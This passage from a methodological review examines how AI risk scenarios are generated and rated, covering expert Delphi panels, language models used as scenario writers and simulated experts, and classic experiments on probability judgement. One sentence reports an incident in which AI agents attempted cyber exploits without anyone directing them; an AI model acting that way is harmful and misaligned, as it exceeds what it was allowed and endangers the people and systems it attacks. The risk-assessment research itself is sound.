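The panel never estimated the chance of at least one catastrophe, and it cannot be calculated from the published averages. Adding such figures does not work, because 18 risks at 10 per cent each would give 180 per cent. If the 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 per cent. They are not independent, and the repository's headings overlap. Saeri and colleagues point out that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon fits under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons". If every catastrophe on the list also counted as one of dangerous capabilities, the chance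 of at least one would be only 21.5 per cent.

Each figure also covers many sequences of events. "Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm" includes both a state building autonomous weapons and a lone individual misusing an ordinary chatbot. One panellist may have pictured malware and another a pathogen. Finer categories would have helped, but the panellists already had to rate each risk for severity, for the vulnerability of 14 sectors, and for the vulnerability and responsibility of several kinds of organisation and user. Saeri and colleagues judged that they could not add more to a three-round study.

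An average can also hide how few panellists gave an estimate close to it. If nine panellists say 3 per cent and one says 75, the mean is 10.2 per cent, which nobody estimated. The team reports that its experts disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes.

### How the severity scale shaped the answers

The scale covered ten kinds of harm, and its top level, "catastrophic", meant, for example, more than a million deaths, losses of at least $100 billion or the global collapse of democracy. A panellist thinking of fraud and another thinking of a pandemic could therefore both answer "10 per cent" and mean very different things. Saeri and colleagues concede that the levels may not match across kinds of harm, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. The level below, "severe", is just as mixed, and includes both a data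 breach affecting more than a million people and the deaths of several hundred thousand.

The financial bands leave a gap between "severe", which ends at $10 billion, and "catastrophic", which begins at $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion has no level. "Catastrophic" originally began at $10 billion, but the six experts in a pilot found that too low. By some estimates, AI-related risks such as cybercrime already cause more damage than that every year. The team raised the threshold but did not add a sixth level to fill the gap, judging that it would make more work for the panellists without adding much precision.

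The bands in the published scale also have no unit of time. One panellist thought that even with pragmatic measures it would be hard to keep the cost of AI discrimination below $20 billion a year. An annual loss of $20 billion falls into the gap, but over the five years of the forecast it comes to $100 billion, which counts as catastrophic. The same estimate can therefore be placed at different levels depending on whether a panellist counts the loss per year or over the whole forecast. The count of 18 risks is sensitive to such choices, and Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across the 10 per cent line.

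The scale did not cover harm to AI systems. Panellists who rated "AI welfare and rights" had to adapt the column for human rights, and several wrote that their low ratings reflected confusion about the question. The team left this risk out of its charts and asked readers not to take the ratings to mean that it is unimportant.

### Recruitment, money and replies

Saeri and colleagues recruited panellists through email invitations, referrals, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Of the 826 people invited by email or referral, 163 (20 per cent) completed the survey; response rates for the professional networks and the public form could not be tracked. Of the 272 panellists, 214 (79 per cent) finished all three rounds. The number who rated each risk ranged from 163 for lack of transparency to 34 for environmental harm, so the result for environmental harm, one of the five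 risks that stayed above 10 per cent, rests on a small group.

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design but, according to the paper, did not influence the data, the analysis or the reporting. The paper has 188 authors, including many of the panellists and two bank employees. The five people who designed the study and analysed the results declare no competing interests.

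People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may well be more worried than their colleagues, and specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than practised forecasters do. Saeri and colleagues admit both points. They reply that telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that general forecasters lack, and that their averages agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. This is a loose standard, since estimates of 10 per cent and 1 per cent would count as agreeing. They describe the figures as a summary of what the experts believe, not as real-world frequencies. The MIT AI Risk Initiative is less careful on its website, where a headline says that 18 risks "carry" a probability of catastrophe of at least 10 per cent.

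The panellists' written comments may be more useful to a scenario writer than their ratings. One expert, commenting on unequal performance across groups, described a formula that overestimates kidney function in some groups of patients, making them less likely to receive a transplant and more likely to die waiting. The comment contains a hazard, a decision that depends on it and a harm, which is most of a scenario. Another expert noted that many developers simply switch on a cloud provider's bias detector and trust it to work. The survey's results give an average rating for each broad category, which captures neither idea.

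### Nine experts and one ransomware attack

SaferAI's panel had a much narrower task, which was to estimate how AI would change a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*). The team approached 43 people, and nine cybersecurity experts agreed to take part. The paper calls them a convenience sample, meaning they were the people the researchers could get, not a representative selection.

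The experts made two rounds of estimates using the IDEA protocol, with an online workshop in between. The model had ten factors, such as the number of attackers, the chance of getting into the company's network and the damage from a successful attack. For each factor, the experts considered five levels of AI ability, each corresponding to the hardest hacking task the AI could reliably solve. One scenario therefore required 50 estimates from each expert, each with a range and a written reason, and the work took weeks or months. The team used language models instead of people to estimate the other eight scenarios.

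The estimates varied most for quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers, and the variation grew as the imagined AI became more capable. Some answers look like mistakes. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline for attacks without AI, apparently having overlooked that baseline. Another gave the same estimate for all five levels of AI capability.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts who disagreed with the group gave wider ranges, as they arguably should if their colleagues know as much as they do. The correlation between the width of an expert's range and the distance of their estimate from the group's average ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. A low correlation may indicate overconfidence, or it may mean that an expert has good private reasons for an unusual view. The team also accepts that the whole group could be far from the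 truth.

Before the panel met, the same team tested how well an expert could review its baseline estimates. Three of the twelve estimates were falsified, and the reviewer objected to all three. The published log gives a fuller account.

| Step of the attack | Team's own estimate | False estimate | Reviewer's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the attacker's code | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high; perhaps 60% |
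| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high, too |
| Collecting files to steal | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be a serious obstacle |

Each comment points in the right direction, but two of the three are mild. Murray and colleagues had warned the reviewer that the scenario might contain false values, so he was presumably more suspicious than usual. They do not report what he said about the nine genuine estimates, and the strength of the result depends heavily on this. A reviewer who picked three of the twelve estimates at random would pick all three false ones once in 220 tries. One who objected to eight at random would include all three about a quarter of the time.

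A perfect score on three items is weak evidence that a reviewer is reliable. Somebody who notices only half of all false estimates would still catch three in a row one time in eight. Because only one person took the test, it also cannot show how much reviewers differ. It does show that a forewarned specialist can recognise badly wrong numbers in a familiar field. It provides no evidence that he would have noticed a missing step or scenario, because the team changed estimates and deleted nothing.

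### Who is on the panel

A panel can only name scenarios that at least one member thinks of. If each of n members independently thinks of a given scenario with probability q, the chance that all of them miss it is (1 − q)ⁿ. With nine members and q = 0.1, this is 0.9⁹, or 39 per cent. With 272 members it is practically zero, so under this assumption large panels appear very unlikely to miss the scenario.

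The formula fails when the members share the same background. If only the people who handle the look-alike vials know about them, then q is zero for every computer scientist, and a panel of 272 computer scientists will miss the vials just as a panel of nine would. Two technicians who would each mention the vials half the time would both miss them only one time in four. Adding a different kind of person usually improves coverage more than adding more of the same.

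Panellists in the study by Saeri and colleagues needed at least two years in a relevant job, such as AI governance or research, or three substantial contributions to the field. Among the 211 who gave a region, 167 were from North America or Europe, three from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two from Africa. Nine of the 227 who gave an employer worked for a frontier AI company. The panel judged that users and affected members of the public are the most vulnerable to AI risks, but the team did not recruit anyone in either capacity. Leaving these groups out matters less when experts rate a fixed list than when they write the list, though people who have never experienced a harm may also rate it badly.

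The nine cybersecurity experts suited the ransomware model better, because most of its steps are attackers' actions. They may have known less about the resulting damage. A clinic's receptionist could explain what happens to the day's patients when the appointment system goes down, which affects both the harm and the pressure to pay a ransom. One way to choose a panel is to find someone with first-hand experience for each of the trigger, the safeguards and the harm in a scenario.

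### What feedback can remove

Delphi feedback shows experts how their estimates differ from the group's, which puts pressure on outliers to revise. This helps when someone has misread the question. An expert who overlooked the baseline, for example, would probably correct the figure after seeing the others. But the same pressure acts on an expert whose estimate differs because of rare knowledge. Suppose eight experts put the chance of some attack between 1 and 4 per cent, and a ninth, who has recently seen one, says 30. The group's median is the same whether the ninth says 30 or 4. If the organisers circulate only the median, the other eight will never learn about the high estimate, and the ninth may well conclude that the attack was a fluke.

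Both teams took precautions against this. Murray and colleagues use the median at the discussion stage to limit the effect of outliers, but also direct the discussion towards disagreements and don't require consensus. Saeri and colleagues gave panellists not only summaries but also the distribution of ratings and the full anonymous comments. The published comments include some from people who kept disagreeing with the majority. One argued that users should bear more responsibility than developers, and compared AI to a knife that nobody can make both useful and safe.

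Rare ideas can still disappear when the organisers write up the results. For each risk, Saeri and colleagues published three to five comments, and one criterion for choosing them was that they reflect a pattern across several experts. This is fair to the panel as a whole, but a scenario that only one panellist thought of cannot meet that criterion. Anyone looking for new scenarios would have to read all the comments.

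In SaferAI's work, some experts suggested that AI could lead to wholly new combinations, such as an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars with an AI-written worm. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their selection favoured attacks that had happened before, but argue that novel scenarios are probably a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. They may be right, but the Trajectory Labs incident, in which AI agents attempted exploits with no criminal directing them, fell within that period. Keeping the experts' suggestion on a list of unassessed candidates would have taken almost no effort.

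A few rules help to keep scenarios that few panellists support. The organisers can accept a scenario from a single person if that person can explain how the harm would happen, and remove it only for a stated reason, never because few people voted for it. They can ask whoever gave the most extreme answer to explain it before anyone revises their answers. They can also list scenarios separately from rating them, so that a low score in one round doesn't remove a scenario from the next. These rules produce a longer and stranger list, which somebody then has to screen.

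### Weighting experts by their record

SaferAI's model gives each of its nine experts equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed an alternative, the classical model, which weights experts based on their answers to test questions to which only the organisers know the answers. For a panel on medication errors, the questions might be about unpublished figures from other hospitals.

For each question, the expert gives three values: one that the true answer has a 5 per cent chance of falling below, one with a 50 per cent chance and one with a 95 per cent chance. These divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert judges uncertainty well, then over many questions about 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the true answers should fall into the four intervals. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that an expert who really was that accurate would do at least as badly by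 chance:

calibration = P( χ² ≥ 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ) )

Here N is the number of questions, sᵢ is the share of true answers that fell into interval i, pᵢ is the expected share, and χ² follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

For example, two experts might each answer ten questions. The first has five true answers in each of the two middle intervals and gets a calibration score of about 0.55. The second gives ranges that are far too narrow. Three true answers lie below them, three lie above and two fall in each middle interval, for a score of about 0.002. The model multiplies calibration by a second score that rewards precise answers, so that experts cannot earn a high weight just by giving very wide ranges. It can also give zero weight to anyone who scores below a chosen cut-off. The first expert will dominate the combined estimate unless the second is vastly more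 precise.

The method needs test questions that resemble the real ones, and these are hard to find for AI. Murray and colleagues note that no objective data connect an AI's score on a hacking benchmark with its effect on real attacks. An organiser could test the experts on last year's ransomware payments, but an expert who knows those figures well may still be poor at predicting what a more capable AI would change.

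The method has a more basic problem when it is used to collect ideas. Giving a poor estimator little weight is reasonable when the organisers are averaging estimates, because a bad estimate makes the average worse. But scenarios cannot be averaged, and the team wants every plausible one that anyone can supply. It loses only the time it takes to reject an implausible one. The pharmacy technician might do badly on ten questions about national error rates, and so deserve almost no weight in the estimate, but still be the only person in the hospital who knows about the vials.

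## Language models as scenario writers and simulated experts

Recruiting and questioning an expert panel takes weeks, while a language model can answer the same questions in minutes. Analysts use models either to write candidate scenarios or to stand in for panel members and estimate how likely or damaging a given scenario is. The evidence for using models as panel members is much stronger, and people can easily mistake it for evidence about scenario writing.

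### How a model drafts candidates

The analyst describes the system to the language model, including what people do with its output, and lists the groups it could affect. For the hospital's dosing assistant, these might include nurses, night pharmacists, patients who speak little English, and parents who continue the treatment at home. The analyst adds reports of incidents from similar uses, then asks the model for possible harms to one group at a time. A general request for "AI risks" often returns only familiar categories such as privacy and bias, as Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) note in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*.

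For the parents, the model might suggest that the assistant gives a dose in millilitres and they measure it with a kitchen spoon that holds more than they think. Polyscene can only combine events that an analyst has written down, but a language model can add details that nobody listed, such as the spoon. The analyst then merges duplicates, and people who know the ward review the rest. Software can find duplicates by comparing their wording, but it may also match "nurse repeats a dose after a shift change" with "nurse repeats a dose because the record is late", which need different remedies.

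*AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) describes an early program of this kind. The program builds a grid with a row for each affected group and a column for each kind of failure, such as a false alarm or a missed case. For each cell, it writes the start of a short story addressed to a member of the group, ending with "you may be harmed because". GPT-3 (a language model from 2020) and 98 crowd workers completed the stories for five systems, including one for hiring and one for diagnosing disease.

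They produced 4,113 answers. Only 7 per cent made no sense or described no harm, and the crowd wrote most of those. The columns proved useful because different failures drew out different harms. For software that looks for abusive messages, missed abuse led to more answers about demeaning treatment of social groups, while false alarms led to more about lost jobs and opportunities.

For the hiring tool, the crowd's answers covered an average of 11.1 distinct kinds of harm per affected group, GPT-3's covered 10.9, and the two combined covered 13.6. The combined list was also the most varied for the other four systems. People and models may well complement each other, since the crowd wrote more about legal trouble and reputation and GPT-3 wrote more about poor service. But some of the gain could come from collecting more answers, because the combined list had six per story, each separate list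 had three, and the comparison did not include six answers from GPT-3 alone.

Nine specialists in responsible AI reviewed the results and found harms they believed they would have missed. They also warned that the program may replace the problem of thinking of harms with the problem of reviewing them. At one minute each, the 4,113 answers would take almost 69 hours to read.

Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) designed *Farsight* for people who are still writing the instructions for an AI product. In an early design study, none of the six participants without a background in responsible AI had ever thought about harm while writing such instructions. Farsight compares the instructions with more than 3,000 news reports from the AI Incident Database and shows up to 30 similar ones. A language model then suggests uses, the people each use would affect, and harms to those people, in a tree that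 the user can edit. The evaluation, which involved 42 employees of a large American technology company, was designed to measure how well people anticipate harms with the tool's help rather than how complete the model's list is.

The incident search can return articles that match a tool's field but not its use. Wang and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical teacher who builds a tool to comment on her pupils' essays. The search returns articles about AI in education, but mostly about pupils who cheat. It also cannot return harms that journalists never reported, so gaps in the database carry over to the new list.

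### Model-written and human-written lists

Few studies compare the two kinds of list directly. The two most detailed studies come from overlapping teams, share some data and rely mainly on one product, a companion chatbot.

Zhou and colleagues took 244 risks that 45 AI practitioners had written from scratch for a chatbot in workshops. They had language models write risks for the same chatbot and found matches for 108 of the 244, or 44 per cent. Some of the other 136 may be far-fetched, and the team compared each risk with only the five most similar candidates. Even so, a company that had used the models instead of the workshops would probably have missed many of the practitioners' ideas.

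The team recommends a set-up in which a model plays many roles, such as a parent, a policymaker and an IT manager. Each role passes its risks on to related roles, and the program favours risks from roles that connect otherwise separate groups. The resulting risks scored about 1.1 points higher for novelty, on a five-point scale, than those from a single request to one model. But the evaluation used only risks that matched one of the practitioners', so risks that only the model produced were not scored. One risk with the top novelty score was users' unhealthy dependence on the chatbot, although a third of the frameworks in the AI Risk Repository already mention overreliance.

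*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) reports on ten workshops with 54 people. Teams discussed either a chatbot or a system that allocates donated kidneys, and only some teams had access to an AI tool. Those with the tool produced 48 per cent more ideas about the chatbot, but this figure includes benefits and remedies.

| Ideas | Chatbot, no AI | Chatbot, with AI | Kidneys, no AI | Kidneys, with AI |
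|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 29 | 68 | 27 | 33 |
| Risks | 80 | 96 | 42 | 46 |
| Remedies | 54 | 78 | 29 | 59 |

For risks alone, the increase was 20 per cent for the chatbot and 10 per cent for the kidney system. Expert raters found the chatbot risks from AI-assisted teams more plausible and more severe, but no more novel. Govers and colleagues noticed that the risks people wrote dealt more with society and the long term, while the tool's suggestions were mostly about what the model could or could not do.

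A model's list may be more useful as a starting point. In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues gave six teams of young chatbot users a list of model-written risks and five teams an equally long list from the practitioners. Each team then worked out the consequences of the chatbot's spread, then the consequences of those. Teams with the model's list found 21.1 risks on average, against 15.6. Both groups averaged 5.2 immediate consequences, so the whole difference was in later consequences. There were only eleven teams, and the researchers counted and sorted the risks but did not rate their plausibility. Every team also started from a list, so the experiment cannot show whether having one narrows people's thinking.

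The form of the material may also affect which harms people identify. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2026), people who engaged with generated stories spread their answers fairly evenly over 17 types of harm, while 79.1 per cent of the other participants' answers concerned privacy or well-being.

The quality of a generated list is hard to judge. Annotators for *Atlas of AI Risks* (2025) judged 93 per cent of a model's risks to be correct, but their agreement with one another was only 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect. *RiskLens* (2026) describes several tools that, like Farsight, link suggestions to documented cases, and *LITMUS* (2026) searches the scientific literature for passages that support or contradict each risk. The literature search works for well-documented risks but works poorly for the rest, so a team that deleted every unsupported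 entry would lose the unfamiliar harms it had hoped the model would suggest.

There is even less evidence on consistency, meaning how much a list changes when the same model gets the same request again. Many of these results also come from models that are now well out of date, especially GPT-3. Newer models surely describe fewer nonsensical harms, but this doesn't show how many real ones they leave out.

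### A Delphi panel played by a model

Researchers have tested simulated experts more thoroughly, because some estimates can be compared with a known answer. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) have a language model play every member of a Delphi panel. Each member is a persona, a short description of someone's background and way of thinking. For cybersecurity questions, the five personas are a network defender, an analyst of malicious code, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer.

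In each round, as in a human panel, each persona gives an estimate, a plausible range and its reasons, but the model also plays the mediator who summarises the answers. The program then combines the final estimates, usually by taking the mean or median.

To test the estimates, Lorenz and Fritz used three public benchmarks that record how often various AI agents succeed at hacking tasks. They hid one result, gave the model the other results and descriptions of the agents, and asked it to estimate the missing figure. Estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, two leading models of 2025, had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true results. Their average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12.3 to 20 points for guessing the average of the visible results. On the one benchmark old enough to have been in their training data, the models did far worse when asked to recall the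 results without any evidence, so they had not simply memorised the answers.

This test used a single round and no mediator, so it supports the panel's estimates but did not test the discussion. Some of the correlation was also easy to achieve, because on one benchmark, BountyBench, agents repair security flaws far more often than they detect them. Predicting the average for each type of task would have given a correlation of 0.79 there. Within each type of task, the panel's correlation was 0.71.

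When the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, that 0.71 fell to 0.30. On the other two benchmarks, the correlation fell from 0.97 to −0.22 and from 0.92 to −0.40. The negative values are probably a by-product of the test. If x is the hidden result and S the sum of all n results, the average of the visible ones is:

(S − x) / (n − 1)

This average is lower when x is higher, so a panel that has no other information and stays close to the average will guess slightly lower for the best agents than for the worst.

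The drop shows that the personas depend on relevant evidence, as a good estimator should. It also suggests that their estimates may be less accurate for future AI systems, which have no name or track record to reason from. On one benchmark, the largest errors came when the hidden agent was better than every agent shown to the panel.

The ranges the personas gave were much less reliable than their estimates, and contained the true result in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark. The personas gave no confidence level for these ranges, but an analyst who treated them as 90 per cent ranges would badly understate the uncertainty.

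### An ambiguous question about ransoms

Lorenz and Fritz also gave their simulated panels the ransomware questions that SaferAI had put to nine human experts. (Fritz is a co-author of SaferAI's report.) The median probability estimates were close to the human ones, but both simulated panels gave strangely low figures for the ransom.

The experts' worksheet stated that 30 per cent of victims pay and that those who pay lose $550,000 on average. It then asked for the mean ransom over successful attacks. The human experts started from $550,000. In each simulated panel, four of the five personas started from the average over all victims, including those who pay nothing:

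0.30 × $550,000 = $165,000

Both readings are defensible. Lorenz and Fritz found the cause by reading how the personas had reached their answers. GPT-5.1's stated reasons included the multiplication, but Opus 4.1's did not, and the figure appeared only in its reasoning trace, the text a model produces before it answers. When the researchers asked explicitly for the amount paid by victims who do pay, all ten personas gave initial estimates within 6 per cent of $550,000.

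The second round had made the problem worse. One Opus persona had read the question as intended and estimated the ransom at $575,000 for the least capable AI. After the mediator reported a mean of $254,000 and pointed out that one expert was notably higher, the persona cut its estimate to $275,000, explaining that it was an outlier. The corresponding GPT-5.1 persona kept its figure and explained why the others might differ. Human panels face the same pressure to conform, but few of their organisers could rewrite the question and repeat the exercise in minutes. A team could use a simulated panel to find unclear questions before specialists spend weeks on them.

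### SaferAI's simulated panel

SaferAI built its own simulated panel from five personas of Claude Sonnet 4.5. It used one round because a second made little difference in early trials. On the ransomware scenario, the panel's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15 per cent. For quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers, the panel's estimates were up to 70 per cent lower than the experts'.

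These differences carried through to the total increase in risk, which was much larger under the human experts' estimates than under the simulated experts', in some cases more than ten times as large. The simulated experts also agreed more with one another. Some of their estimates made little sense, because the effect of AI fell as the AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues accept that the simulated totals may be systematically too low, which matters because their other eight scenarios have no human estimates for comparison.

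Raising all simulated estimates would not be a safe correction, because different models depart from the human figures in different directions. For the most capable AI, Lorenz and Fritz obtained these medians on the same scenario:

| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

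Opus 4.1 estimated almost six times as many attackers as the humans did, while Sonnet 4.5, from the same company, tended to give lower estimates than the humans for such quantities. The two teams also used different prompts. Nobody knows the true numbers, so the human panel could be the one that is wrong.

### Why five personas are not five experts

Five personas of one model have learned from the same data, so they tend to make the same mistakes. In the first round of the ransomware study, two personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while the same persona on two models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the difference between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4. The personas' final agreement is therefore weak evidence that they are right. In another replication, Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five specialists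 with five copies of one general forecaster, and the results changed by only two or three points.

Averaging several estimates helps because independent errors partly cancel out. If each estimate has an error variance of σ² and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average of n estimates is:

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the correlation ρ is 0.8, five personas are equivalent to about 1.2 independent experts, and a thousand to no more than 1.25. Using models from several companies should lower the correlation, though perhaps not to the level of a human panel. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports that current models' attitudes to risk cluster in a narrow part of the human range.

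The same problem affects lists of scenarios. A model playing a pharmacy technician can draw on anything it has learned about pharmacies, so it may well mention look-alike vials, a well-known hazard. But it has no information that two such vials stand side by side on this hospital's shelf, and giving it the role of a nurse or a risk manager would not supply that information.

### From good estimates to good scenarios

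The benchmark test, in which a model's estimates correlated at 0.98 with the truth, gives little evidence that the model can list what can go wrong in a field. The researchers supplied the question, the evidence, the unit and the list of agents, whereas a scenario writer has to come up with the question. Errors in estimates can also be measured, but the results don't show which scenarios are missing. The simulated experts could have estimated all ten factors of the ransomware attack perfectly without mentioning what happens to a clinic's patients when the appointment system goes down, because nobody had asked them about it.

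Some researchers already use language models as both simulated experts and scenario writers. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) have one model play five energy experts, who choose the factors that will shape Germany's energy transition up to 2050. The panel settled on 15 factors with three possible states each, which allows 3¹⁵, or about 14 million, combinations. Software then simulates how these factors influence one another over time. The transcripts, which are more than 250,000 words long, record the discussion, so a reader can trace why the panel chose a factor. But they can't show factors the panel never discussed, and every later step depends on the 15 it chose. Ross and Ross instruct the personas to argue, but also require them to agree on one answer for each item, which could remove an idea that only one persona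 had.

### Cost, speed and the order of work

The practical case for simulated panels is still strong. Lorenz and Fritz repeated SaferAI's ransomware study for about $11 with GPT-5.1 and $76 with Opus 4.1. Each run took 11 minutes, compared with weeks or months for the human experts. A team can also rerun a simulated panel when the evidence changes. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated a 2019 study of sea-level rise from melting ice sheets and added measurements published since then, GPT-5.1's estimates fell by 11 to 28 per cent. A new model could overturn an AI risk assessment within months, so these assessments need updating far more often than anyone could reconvene a human panel.

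It probably matters whether people or the model write scenarios first. Participants in Govers and colleagues' workshops generally wanted to develop their own ideas before using the tool, and found it most useful when they got stuck. One admitted that, under time pressure, the team became "less critical of what the tool said". A hospital could therefore ask its staff for scenarios first, then run the model for each affected group, and take the additions back to the staff while there is still time to discuss them. If the model suggests look-alike vials, for example, the technician can check whether there are any on the shelf.

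## Experiments on what people overlook and overrate

Somebody has to judge how complete the hospital's list of scenarios is and how likely each entry is, whether staff or a language model wrote it. Psychologists have studied both kinds of judgement in controlled experiments since the 1970s, mostly with students, who answered questions about cars, causes of death and world politics. They have repeatedly found that people give too little weight to whatever a list leaves out and too much to a story with convincing details.

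### A car that fails to start

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a fault tree for a car that won't start. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, engine, and mischief such as vandalism) and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 trips delayed by a starting failure and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Some people saw a pruned tree with three of the named branches removed. The instructions warned everyone that the named branches probably didn't cover all possibilities.

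Anyone who noticed that branches were missing should have added their share to "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the figures. The last column shows how large "other" should have been, judging by the answers of the 93 students and 13 professional mechanics who saw the full tree.

| Branches removed | Who saw the pruned tree | "Other", full tree | "Other", pruned tree | "Other", if people had noticed the gaps |
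|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting, ignition, mischief | 29 students | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Battery, fuel, engine | 26 students | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Starting, ignition, mischief | 16 mechanics | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. They may have done slightly better than this suggests. Mechanics with the full tree gave 38.1 points to the three branches missing from the pruned tree. Those with the pruned tree moved 15.5 of these points (about 41 per cent) to "other", while students with the same tree moved 16 per cent. With so few mechanics, the difference could be due to chance, and even they failed to account for more than half of the missing points.

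Because the estimates had to add up to 100, any share of the removed branches that people didn't assign to "other" went to the branches still listed. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26 to 43 per cent among students who saw the first pruned tree. The total isn't fixed in a risk assessment, and a second study suggests that it would fall, since people who saw a pruned tree also judged starting failures from all causes to be less likely. A team with a short list may therefore underestimate the total risk as well as misjudge where it comes from.

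Whether a branch was detailed or only a heading made little difference to people's estimates of how much trouble it would cause. But when the researchers presented one set of problems as two branches, people attributed about 30 per cent more of the failures to it. If the hospital's form has one line for "staff errors" and separate lines for "wrong data" and "wrong calculation", raters will probably blame the software too much.

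Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, consider three explanations for the low estimates of "other", and each suggests a different remedy. People may not think of the missing causes, in which case prompts should help. The branches may have unclear boundaries, so that somebody who thinks of a corroded starter cable files it under "battery", in which case better definitions should help. Or people may trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes. That trust is often reasonable but is misplaced for a first draft, so the organisers can tell raters that the tree is a draft.

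### Deaths in the newspaper

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can recall or imagine examples, a habit that psychologists call the availability heuristic. It works fairly well because common events are usually easier to recall, but it fails when something other than frequency makes an event memorable.

In *Judged frequency of lethal events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the frequency of 41 causes of death. In one study, they told participants that road accidents killed about 50,000 people a year and asked them to estimate the annual tolls of the other 40 causes. Slovic and colleagues later compared the estimates with the deaths that two newspapers, one on each coast, reported in alternate months of one year. Four of the causes show the pattern.

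| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Participants' estimate | Deaths reported in the two papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 99 | 564 | 61 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 5,582 | 486 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 1,476 | 1 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 7,109 | 16 |

Participants thought that homicide killed almost four times as many people as diabetes, when diabetes actually killed twice as many as homicide. Their estimates correlated closely with the number of deaths reported in two newspapers (0.89 and 0.85), after controlling for the actual number of deaths. Slovic and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the newspapers caused the errors, because editors also respond to what their readers find important.

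Availability probably doesn't explain everything in the table. Participants generally overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones, but people who were unsure and stayed close to a middling number would do the same. The starting figure also affected the estimates. A group told of 1,000 deaths from electrocution, instead of 50,000 on the roads, gave lower estimates for most causes, in some cases by a factor of five. The worksheet for SaferAI's ransomware panel also gave a starting figure, a ransom of $550,000.

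Most entries in an incident database come from the press, so an analyst who has spent a month reading one is in much the same position as these newspaper readers. Warning people about the biases is not enough. When Lichtenstein and colleagues told participants to avoid them, the participants still could not correct for them. A table of actual frequencies would help more, where one exists.

### Why a longer story can seem more likely

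An event can't be less likely than the same event combined with something else. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman call judgements that break this rule the conjunction fallacy. Their best-known example is Linda, a fictional former philosophy student who cared deeply about discrimination and marched against nuclear power. Of 142 students, 85 per cent thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller.

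One objection is that people read plain "bank teller" as "bank teller who isn't a feminist". To address this, Tversky and Kahneman gave each person a list of five statements to rank by probability, with only one of the two bank teller statements in it. Collins reports in *Debating the conjunction fallacy* that, among the 86 participants, the average rank was 3.3 for the feminist bank teller and 4.4 for the bank teller, where 1 is the most probable. How people read "bank teller" therefore can't explain the whole effect.

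The version of the conjunction fallacy experiment most relevant to risk scenarios involved 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting conference in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The typical estimate was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that the first group never saw the other statement, so it can't have understood "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion".

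One defence of the forecasters is that the second group had learnt of a route to the suspension that the first group may never have considered, and it is sensible to raise an estimate after learning of a new route. On this view, the first group's mistake was failing to imagine that route. The experiment can't settle whether the forecasters gave the detailed story too much probability or the plain event too little, since the two groups' answers would conflict either way.

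The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that many such errors disappear when researchers ask for frequencies instead of probabilities. Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* follows the dispute in detail. Tversky and Kahneman had themselves found that, in a question about heart attacks, the share of people who made the error fell from 65 to 25 per cent when participants estimated how many of 100 men fitted each description. But frequencies do not always remove the error. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records mixed results from a 2021 replication with 1,032 people, in which the error appeared again for Linda but not for James, the subject of a second profile. The fallacy is real, but its size depends on the material, so a detailed scenario is not necessarily overrated.

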